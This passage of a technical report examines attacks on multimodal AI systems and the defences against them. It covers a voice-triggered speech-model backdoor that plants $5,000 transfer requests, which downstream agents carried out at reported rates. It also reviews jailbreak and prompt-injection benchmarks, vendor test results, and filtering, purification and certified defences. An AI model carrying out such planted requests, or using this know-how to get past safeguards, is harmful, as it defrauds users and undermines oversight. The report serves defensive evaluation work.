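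The attack is less reliable than the table suggests. It succeeded on Whisper-medium between 50% and 68% of the time when four other actors were the targets. When Dench's voice was limited to telephone frequencies, the success rate fell to an average of 53% and varied widely between training runs. Some people who sound like the target also trigger the attack. For one target, the phrase appeared in 10.9% of recordings of the most similar voices.

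Krčo and colleagues also trained models to add or remove a "not" while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. This worked in 35% of the usable recordings of the target, while an uncompromised model made the same change by mistake in 3.4%. A reversed sentence is harder to notice than a fixed phrase, but this attack reduced overall transcription quality more.

In a simulated bank, the compromised model added a request for a $5,000 transfer to the target's words and passed the transcript to an AI agent. The chance of a transfer is

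$$P(\text{transfer}) = P(\text{inserted}) \times P(\text{executed} \mid \text{inserted})$$

Whisper-medium inserted the request in 93.2% of the target's recordings. Claude Opus then carried out 82.3% of the inserted requests that the researchers passed on, and Claude Haiku carried out 47.9%. Multiplying the insertion rate by each of these gives an overall success rate of roughly 77% for Opus and 45% for Haiku. With transcripts from the smaller Qwen model, GPT-4o carried out 94.8% of the requests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents may behave differently.

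Defences against prompt injection are poorly suited to this attack. They try to stop the agent from following instructions in a web page or a receipt, but here the request is part of the user's own message, which the agent is supposed to follow. Someone who reads only the transcript can't see the trigger, because the transcript doesn't record whose voice it was.

Further training on ordinary speech helped some models more than others. On Whisper-medium, it cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less for both targets tested, even without recordings of the target. On the smaller Qwen model, training on one clean collection lowered the rate from 42% to 19% for one target but only from 51% to 46% for the other. Disguising voices before transcription also sharply reduced how often the backdoor activated, but an attacker who prepared for that defence largely restored the attack. A company can't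 assume that adapting a model to its own needs will remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had already trained language models with backdoors that persisted through safety training.

### What checks on components can show

A digital signature proves that a file is identical to the one the signer approved, so it can reveal that somebody has swapped or altered a model on a download site. It doesn't show whether the model was tampered with during the signer's training. In the voice attack, the culprit could be a compromised supplier or a malicious employee, whose model would carry a valid signature.

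Records of origin list where a component came from, which earlier model its developers started with and which data they used. They help a buyer avoid unknown sources. They are even more useful after someone finds a flaw in an encoder, because a company can look up which of its products contain it. But the records contain only what the supplier knew and chose to disclose, so data poisoned by an outsider would be listed under the name of a dataset that seems legitimate.

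To find a backdoor, a trigger scan typically searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces the same strange output. This can find a sticker or an added sound, but the scan's designers have to assume what kind of trigger to look for. Such a scan can miss a backdoor triggered by a person's normal voice, because the voice isn't a change to the input and nobody can test a model on every voice.

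Inspecting a model's internal activity may help detect a backdoor, and Krčo and colleagues recommend research on it. In their compromised Whisper model, the difference between the target and other speakers accounted for 72% of the variation along the main axis of the encoder's internal activity, which might look suspicious to an auditor. But the figure was below 1% for another version of the backdoor that succeeded about as often. A model's ability to tell speakers apart is weak evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary speech models also retain information about who is speaking.

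Clean test scores are the weakest evidence, because a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If a share *q* of all inputs contain it, a random test of *n* inputs includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a person speaks in one of every million recordings, a test of 10,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of including their voice. Even then, the tester might dismiss a single bad transcript as an ordinary error. If the test recordings come from a source that never includes that person, a larger test doesn't help. The compromised Whisper-medium model produced no planted phrases on any of the three standard speech tests. Its error rates rose, but a buyer who receives only the compromised model has no earlier scores to compare them with.

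A company could run a second speech model from an unrelated supplier and compare the transcripts. If a backdoor made one model add a transfer request, the transcripts would differ, unless both models had the same backdoor or shared the same compromised encoder. Running two models roughly doubles the cost of transcription, and ordinary disagreements between them would cause false alarms, so the check makes most sense for requests that move money.

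A company that finds a backdoor in a model has to retrain the model and test whether the trigger still works, or replace the model with one from a supplier it trusts more. It can't correct a faulty line of code, as vLLM's developers did, because the behaviour is spread across the model's parameters.

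## Testing a multimodal system before release

The attack success rate from a pre-release test depends on how the test is set up as well as on the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of the model as a coding agent in which the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios (32.5%).

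### How to build a test

Testers first need a threat model that specifies who is attacking, what the attacker knows and can change, and what result counts as harm. For example, a restaurant that plants instructions on a receipt never sees the assistant's reply, while an employee attempting a jailbreak can read the reply and try again repeatedly. Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive. In it, the attacker can tune attacks on the test scenarios themselves and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with repeated attempts.

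Testers also choose the surfaces to attack, such as the files of a software project, a web page or a screenshot. A good result on one surface is weak evidence of security on another. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

Someone then has to judge each attempt. For an injection, a program can often check whether the forbidden action took place. Written answers need a person or another model as judge, and the judge's errors matter more the safer the system is. Suppose 0.2% of attacks really succeed, and the judge catches all of these but also mistakes 1% of the failed attacks for successes. The measured rate is

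$$0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.01 \approx 1.2\%$$

and most of that is the judge's error.

A system that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful ones, so the test also needs harmless requests. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 would help with malicious programming, it used 61 requests that the model should refuse and 61 sensitive ones that it should carry out, and ran each ten times. The model refused 89% of the requests it should refuse and carried out 99.8% of the others.

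### Thirteen attacks and fifteen defences

Researchers often test their own attack or defence under their own conditions, which makes the results hard to compare. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collects 13 published jailbreak attacks and 15 defences in one open toolbox. It compares complete attacks, while *MMJailBench* varies the components of a jailbreak one at a time.

Its harmful requests cover 9 areas of risk, divided into 50 categories. A language model wrote them as questions, commands and statements, and an image generator made a picture for each from its key words. Of the 13 attacks, five are white-box and eight are black-box. Of the 15 defences, 13 work outside the model by altering or screening inputs or checking outputs, and two change the model's training or the way it generates text.

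A judge gives every response three scores: harmfulness *H* from 1 to 10, alignment with the request *A* from 1 to 5, and level of detail *D* from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds if

$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3$$

The condition on detail excludes answers too vague to be useful. It also means that a response with scores of 9, 5 and 2 counts as a failed attack, while one with 3, 3 and 3 counts as a success. To find the rare but severe failures that Jia and colleagues want to expose, a reader has to look at the harmfulness scores as well as the success rate.

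The separate scores help explain some low success rates. One attack that disguises the request succeeded 54.7% of the time against Google's Gemma 3 but only 0.3% against DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2's answers averaged 1.19 for alignment, on a scale that starts at 1, so they had almost nothing to do with the request. The model probably failed to interpret the disguised request.

The average detail scores include safe answers, and a long, considerate refusal also counts as detailed. GPT-5 had the highest average of the ten models, 3.70, on an attack that uses writing in images, although only 4.2% of those attacks succeeded. Jia and colleagues take high detail scores as confirmation that models give explicit harmful answers once a jailbreak works, but an average over all responses can't confirm this.

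Among commercial models, the disguised requests succeeded 7.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 15.3% against GPT-5, 50.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.2% against Qwen3-VL-Plus. Another attack was more effective against at least one model, so a test with any single attack would have ranked the models differently.

How well a defence works also depends on the attack. On GPT-4o, a defence called JailGuard cut the success rate of one attack from 23% to 3.1%, but cut that of the disguised requests only from 56.6% to 56.1%. Another, QGuard, cut the success rate of the disguised requests to 0.1%, but that of the first attack only to 18.7%. A company that tested either product against just one of these attacks could have concluded that it worked very well or hardly at all.

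QGuard's 0.1% attack success rate would be impressive if it still let through harmless requests in the same format. The main results for the defences include only attack success rates, and a guard that blocked every request in an odd format would score just as well.

Safety training cut the success rate of one attack on LLaVA-1.5 from 20.2% to 1.2%, while the rate for the disguised requests rose from 0.67% to 1.13%. Jia and colleagues suggest that such training can create new weaknesses. They may be right, but the increase is poor evidence because it was from 10 to 17 successes in 1,500 cases, which could easily be due to chance.

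### Why fixed lists of attacks age

Once a list of attacks is public, developers can train their models on it, either deliberately or because it turns up in web data. Scores then improve even if the models are no better at resisting new attacks. Anthropic has stopped reporting one outside benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

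Defences also tend to score better on old lists of attacks, because their designers usually know those attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security and cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

How testers select attacks can also distort comparisons between models. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacker models to find prompts that worked on earlier GPT models. The earlier models therefore do badly on the set by design, and some of the newer model's advantage comes from the selection. OpenAI acknowledges the first point and partly addresses the second by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

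Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection with a similar problem. The benchmark came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government institutes for AI testing. Participants looked for attacks on leading models, and the benchmark contains 1,130 that worked on many of them. Anthropic notes that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others because the model was one of the competition's targets.

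### Attackers who adapt, and people paid to try

Developers increasingly use AI models to carry out adaptive attacks. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on a copy of the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%.

An automated attacker relies on certain kinds of attack, and a model trained against it learns to resist those kinds in particular. Testing the model with the same attacker can therefore overstate its resistance to other attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 show how much this can matter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results for indirect injection, and Anthropic published results for the same three models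 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite order, with Sol the easiest to attack in OpenAI's test and the hardest in Gray Swan's. The tests also count attempts differently, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a buyer choosing among the three could have made opposite decisions depending on which test they read.

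A test labeled "adaptive" also needs checking, because the attacks may not have been adapted to the model being tested. For its coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade had developed its attacks on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on the new ones. The attacks were well tuned to the scenarios but not to Opus 5, so the low success rates partly measure how poorly old attacks transfer to a new model.

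Outside testers try attacks that neither the developer nor its automated attacker has tried, and a bounty gives them a reason to keep looking after the easy attempts fail. For earlier models, Anthropic reported results from a live bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card, so customers had the model before the bounty had produced any results.

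### Coding, screens and browsers

Anthropic gives results for three surfaces, all for models with extended thinking switched on. Each cell below shows the result without additional safeguards before the arrow and with them after it. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser.

| Surface | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
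|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
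| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

A company can't choose a model for one surface based on its results on another. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were about equally hard to attack in coding, but in the browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded eight times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 5. Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in the browser but clearly less robust than Opus 5 in computer use.

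The averages also don't show how successes are distributed across scenarios. Opus 5's 0.54% rate in computer use represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The zeros in the browser tests also depend on a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, because Anthropic ran those tests in its Claude Cowork product with auto mode, which adds the classifier. Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently, but the table has results only for both together, which is not enough to test that claim.

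The browser test also omits the ordinary configuration, the model with probes alone, which customers get when they leave auto mode off. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the 3.70% describes a setup that no customer has. In an older test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic compared three conditions: the model alone, the model with its original safeguards and the model with improved ones. A similar three-way comparison here would have shown how much of the protection comes from the classifier. The injection results also don't show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

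### What zero out of 129 proves

With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be above zero. If attackers can break a share *p* of all such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

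$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

So the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would make the limit too low, at 0.23%. Ten attempts on the same scenario involve the same web page, task and safeguards. If the first fails, the next will probably fail too, so they provide much less information than ten new scenarios would.

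With auto mode, Opus 4.8 lost one scenario and Opus 5 lost none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that Opus 5 is harder to hijack in the browser comes from the tests without safeguards, in which Opus 4.8 lost 81 scenarios and Opus 5 lost 11.

Even the 2.3% applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. The calculation accounts for bad luck in the choice of scenarios, but not for attacks that none of the testers thought of.

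### From one attempt to fifteen

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. These figures are for the model without additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, the probability of at least one success in fifteen would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{15} \approx 3.0\%$$

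The reported figure is a third lower. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The gap makes sense if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that one scenario in 30 has a 6% chance of being broken per attempt and the rest have none. The average for a single attempt is 6% / 30 = 0.2%. Over fifteen attempts, the chance of breaking the weak scenario rises to 1 − 0.94<sup>15</sup>, or about 60%, so the average over all scenarios is 60% / 30 = 2.0%. The 6% and the one in 30 are invented, but they reproduce both published numbers.

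Other models show a larger gap between the success rate expected from independent attempts and the reported rate. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20.0%. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface are more extreme. At 17.8% per attempt, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, and 200 would almost certainly do so, but the reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

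When successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios, extrapolating from the single-attempt success rate overestimates how many scenarios will fall to repeated attempts. It may also obscure the few scenarios where repeated attempts are much more likely to succeed. A report should therefore give the success rate at several numbers of attempts and list the results for each scenario.

### Which published numbers can be compared

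Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from Gray Swan's benchmark, but they use different versions of it. OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time within fifteen attempts, in a test of 1,810 attacks with safeguards on. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5, in a test of 1,130 attacks without safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's. If OpenAI's version were harder for every model by the same proportion, Opus 5 would score about 2.7% on it, still well below Astra, but this is a guess based on one model.

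Comparisons within a single report are safer. Anthropic tested other companies' models alongside its own, and the most robust of the other companies' models, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts. The Decoder gives 2.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The other companies' models ran as their customers get them, possibly with safeguards that the Claude models lacked in this test, which would make Anthropic's lower rate more impressive.

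Astra's result was much better in OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, where it resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.79% is a per-attack average, and the attacks came from GPT-Red, so it can't be compared with the 8.5%.

Newer models have already made these results out of date. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 24 November 2026, the recent system cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page did not include one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

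None of these injection figures separate images or audio from text. Anthropic's browser test combines results for attacks the model encountered in screenshots and in the page's text. Gray Swan's benchmark combines computer use with coding and other tools. OpenAI tests image input separately, using forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, and found Astra generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test doesn't include the same requests in text alone, so it can't show whether the pictures made a difference. To find out, a company has to rely on academic studies that compare matched versions, such as those by Azulay and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, or run its own.

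### A test plan for adding image upload

When a company wants to let customers upload pictures to a text assistant it has already tested, its existing collection of harmful requests is the best place to start testing, because the company can put each request into several forms and compare the results.

| Form of the request | What a difference from plain text would reveal |
|---|---|
| Text with a blank picture | Whether the mere presence of a picture changes refusals |
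| Text with a relevant picture | Whether the picture's content weakens refusals |
| The request written legibly inside a picture | Whether refusals still work when the model reads the words from an image |
| Text and picture that are harmless apart and harmful together | Whether the system judges the combination |

For the last form, the matching text version describes the picture in words.

Matched cases can reveal small differences with a modest number of requests. Testers count only the requests where the text and picture results differ. Suppose that, out of 300 requests, the assistant refuses 18 in text but answers them when they include a picture, and does the opposite with 4. If pictures made no difference, each of these 22 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 tests. The picture almost certainly weakens refusals,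 even though the overall refusal rate fell by less than 5 percentage points.

Injection needs its own test cases because the customer is the victim of the attack. The testers can plant an instruction in a picture with a harmless effect that a program can detect, such as including a certain word in the reply. They should also ask the assistant to transcribe the picture, to check that it can read the planted text. If customers can upload several pictures or continue an old conversation, the tests should cover instructions in one picture that affect how the assistant handles another.

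The harmless pictures should resemble what customers will send, including those the system might wrongly refuse, such as prescriptions, beach photographs, news pictures of violence, and forms full of printed directions. If the system wrongly refuses none of about 300 harmless uploads, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of wrong refusals is below 1%. Detecting a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 uploads.

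These tests should go through the product's upload page, because sending perfect images straight to the model skips the decoder, the resizing step, the filters and the tools. Testers should use every file type the product accepts, in small and very large sizes, and save the exact image that reaches the model. Running the same cases on the model alone then helps locate faults. If the model behaves safely alone but not in the product, the fault is in the surrounding software. Malformed files should be tested separately on an isolated copy of the server, since that test aims to crash it.

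Each attack should run at least ten times, because models don't always give the same answer. After the company has fixed what it found, it should pay a few outsiders to attack the product for several days, with a reward for each new method that works. It should then add their successful attacks to the collection. It should also withhold some cases from the engineers who tune the filters, to test whether the filters work on attacks those engineers haven't seen.

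The company has to repeat the tests after any change to the model, the decoder or the resizing step. Raising the image size limit, for example, can make small planted text legible to a model that previously couldn't read it. The model can also change without any action by the company. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A few hundred cases can run automatically after every update, and the full set whenever the model changes. The testers should compare the new results with the old ones case by case, because the total could stay at 12 failures even if 5 cases were fixed and 5 others began to fail.

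## Checking and cleaning inputs before the model reads them

Once testing shows which attacks succeed against its product, a company can stop some of them by inspecting or altering each upload before the model reads it. It needs several measures because each stops only some kinds of attack.

### From upload to model

The server should first confirm that a file has the format its name suggests. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* warns that the sender supplies the declared type and can easily fake it. It recommends checking the file's signature, a few bytes that identify the format, though not as the only check. Together with limits on formats and decompressed size, this keeps out disguised programs and files that would exhaust the server's memory, but not a valid photograph with planted text. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, prescribes keeping failed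 files in quarantine until someone has reviewed them.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus recommends generating the checking software automatically from a precise model of the file format, to reduce the risk of flaws in the software itself.

The server can then rebuild the picture by decoding the file in an isolated process and writing only the pixels to a new file in a plain format. According to GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, converting data to another format can destroy most malicious active content. But the new file still contains any instruction printed in the picture, so OWASP's stronger claim that rewriting an image destroys any malicious content injected into it is wrong for a multimodal model.

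Rebuilding is also a good time to resize the picture to dimensions the model accepts. Every later check then examines the pixels the model will receive, and no hidden instruction can appear when the picture is shrunk after the checks. For a PDF, the server can turn each page into a picture and discard the original text. White words on a white page are then as invisible to the model as they are to a person, but the model has to read small print from an image.

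Rebuilding an image normally also drops its metadata, unless the software copies it across. Truesec, a security company, recommends rewriting images partly to remove extraneous content, and OWASP advises replacing the file name with one the application generates. Removing the metadata and replacing the file name stops instructions in either from reaching the prompt, but doesn't change the picture itself. Phones often store the camera's orientation in the metadata, so the software has to rotate the picture before discarding the metadata, or the model may receive the picture sideways.

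Text and speech recognition convert images and audio into text that a filter can scan for planted instructions or a guard model can check against a policy. This works only if the recogniser picks up the same words as the model. The model may read faint letters that the recogniser misses, and an adversarial perturbation contains no words to recognise. A transcript also loses the tone of voice. Even with perfect recognition, a filter that looks for commands will let through a false statement such as "our bank details have changed", which honest suppliers also send.

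Daily Security Review reports that Trail of Bits recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive tool calls, particularly when an uploaded image contains text. This suits a product whose users rarely upload images containing text. Every receipt contains text, so the expense assistant would ask for confirmation on every upload, and employees would probably soon approve the requests without reading them.

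A preview of the version the model will receive lets the user catch some of what the scan misses. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a demonstration where the user gave Google's command-line assistant a harmless-looking picture and the assistant offered no preview. A preview can expose text that appears only after resizing, but not a perturbation too faint to notice, and it doesn't help when an agent fetches pictures with nobody watching. Converting sound can create the same problem as resizing, according to the abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), but a preview of a recording would take as long to play as the recording.

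Finally, the software should label each file with its source, so that the rest of the system can treat outside material as untrusted. If the label is only a note in the prompt, the model may ignore it. Malik and colleagues tested a similar note, which warned models that the picture might be, or certainly was, adversarially altered. Under strong attack, the warning helped models with an ordinary encoder only marginally. A label is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it, for example by blocking a change to a supplier's bank details when the request came from an emailed picture. Labels address indirect prompt injection, but they don't help against a jailbreak or correct an amount that a perturbation made the model misread.

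### Disrupting a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a precisely computed pattern, so altering the picture may disrupt the pattern. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and added noise changes every pixel by a small random amount. Purification redraws the picture with a generative model. The software adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and then a diffusion model trained to clean up noisy pictures removes the noise.

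Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, compared these defences, including their own method, DiffCAP, on the open model LLaVA 1.5. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on clean pictures and then on attacked ones.

| Defence | General questions | Questions about text in the picture |
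|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 |
| JPEG-based compression | 68.8 → 45.8 | 34.6 → 21.1 |
| Purification (DiffPure) | 67.3 → 66.0 | 20.9 → 22.2 |
| Purification (DiffCAP) | 70.3 → 68.5 | 28.3 → 28.9 |
| Hardened encoder (FARE) | 68.3 → 30.5 | 27.6 → 10.9 |

Purification restored most of the accuracy on general questions, but it made the model worse at reading text. On clean pictures, the model lost about 6% of its correct answers to general questions with DiffCAP. It lost 24% of its correct answers about text with DiffCAP and 44% with DiffPure. DiffPure always adds the same amount of noise, while DiffCAP stops once more noise hardly changes the encoder's output. Even DiffCAP's loss on text is serious for an assistant that reads receipts, because it affects every harmless upload.

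The table overstates how well purification works compared with the hardened encoder. The attacker in this test could see inside the model but didn't know about any defence placed in front of it, such as purification. The hardened encoder is part of the model, so the attacker could take it into account.

Purification doesn't recover the original picture. In tests on a standard set of very small photographs, Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that the attack moved pictures an average of 1.08 units from the originals, and that after purification they were 3.64 units away. Purification helps because it makes slightly different copies of a picture more alike. With the purifier's internal randomness held fixed, a cluster of such copies shrank to about a quarter of its original radius, so the attacker's change made less difference to the result.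 *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely reverse them. This smoothing can erase details such as small print.

Adding plain noise takes much less compute, and it worked surprisingly well for Malik and colleagues. Under attack, it raised the accuracy of a model with an ordinary encoder from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. The encoder's vectors for an attacked picture seem to be unstable, and noise tends to push them back towards the vectors for the clean picture. Their similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

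Adaptive attacks weaken both noise and purification defenses, and early results can greatly overestimate how well these defenses work. Liu and Wei report that estimates of a classifier's accuracy under attack with diffusion purification fell from 70.6% to about 46% and then to 16.8% as evaluations became stricter.

None of these methods removes a printed sentence unless it damages the picture so badly that the model can't read the receipt either.

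### Encoders trained on altered pictures

Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive to perturbations. In adversarial training, they repeatedly compute a harmful change to a training picture and then adjust the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\ x+\delta)\right]$$

*L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part searches for the change *δ*, within the limit *ε*, that makes the answer as wrong as possible. The outer part searches for the parameters *θ* that keep this worst-case error small on average over the training pictures *x*.

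Malik and colleagues tested the resulting model on four sets of questions about pictures, with pixel values changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. With ordinary CLIP as its encoder, the model answered 54.6% correctly on clean pictures and none under the strongest attack. With an encoder hardened at large scale, followed by adversarial training of the parts behind it, the model answered 49.4% correctly on clean pictures and 30.2% under attack. It still lost nearly two fifths of its correct answers, but that is a large improvement on losing all of them.

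The adversarial training works only if the model already has a hardened encoder. When the same training was applied to a model with ordinary CLIP, its clean accuracy fell to 36.5% and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

Hardening the encoder can harm a model's ability to read text in pictures less than purification does. LLaVA correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in clean pictures when it used the larger of two encoders hardened on pictures and text together, compared with 42.9% when it used ordinary CLIP. The hardened encoder was also a bigger network than ordinary CLIP, which may have helped. Under the strongest attack, the score with the hardened encoder fell to 17.8%. Companies that use a commercial model can't replace its encoder, so this defence is mainly available to developers and to companies that run open models.

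### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, gives a mathematical guarantee, which no test score can. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original barely shifts the whole collection of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change shorter than the certified radius:

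$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

*σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. *p<sub>A</sub>* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p<sub>B</sub>* is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability to a position on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With *σ* = 0.25, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.9 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that such a guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses.

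The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a length of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 18.3$$

That is about 57 times the radius. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 8 steps to about 100 of the values. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, the radius covers a seventh of a step per value, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Changing a single pixel from white to black is a change of length 1.7, so even one letter of planted text is far outside the guarantee. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

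More noise would give a larger radius if the answers stayed equally consistent, but they become less consistent. Reaching 18.3 with the same probabilities would take a *σ* of about 14, which would turn the picture into pure static because the whole range from black to white is 1.

Open-ended text adds another difficulty, because the vote requires answers that can be counted. If a hundred noisy copies produce a hundred differently worded descriptions, no answer has a majority and there is no radius to certify. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having a second model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning. The guarantee then applies only to the class, so an answer about a receipt can be certified harmless and still give the wrong total.

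The guarantee also depends on the second model, which judges the answers. Seferis and colleagues prove that it holds even if the judge makes mistakes, provided the judge errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. Real judges may err more often in one direction. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but also passes 20% of the harmful ones. It will label 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56% of the answers harmless, so the system could certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist.

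Certification is also slow. On four data-centre processors, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and about 38 seconds for 1,000. Using 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the radius at their noise level of 0.5 would be only about 1.6. Smoothing is therefore more promising for a system with a few fixed outputs, such as a robot that can only stop, turn or move forward, than for an assistant that writes freely. The guarantee also covers only changes to the picture, so it no longer holds if the user changes the question.

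### Sound and video

Sound and video have fewer tested defences. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note a lack of defences against jailbreaks in these media in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*. Jiang and colleagues add that existing defences mostly deal with attacks through one modality at a time, which is a particular weakness for video, where pictures, speech and subtitles arrive together.

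A server can check a whole uploaded recording before the model receives any of it. A live voice assistant has to answer almost at once, so it can check only the sound that has arrived so far, and the rest of a sentence may change its meaning. Waiting for the end of the sentence makes the check more reliable but delays the reply. The assistant could start working on an answer while the check continues, as long as it makes no tool calls until the check finishes.

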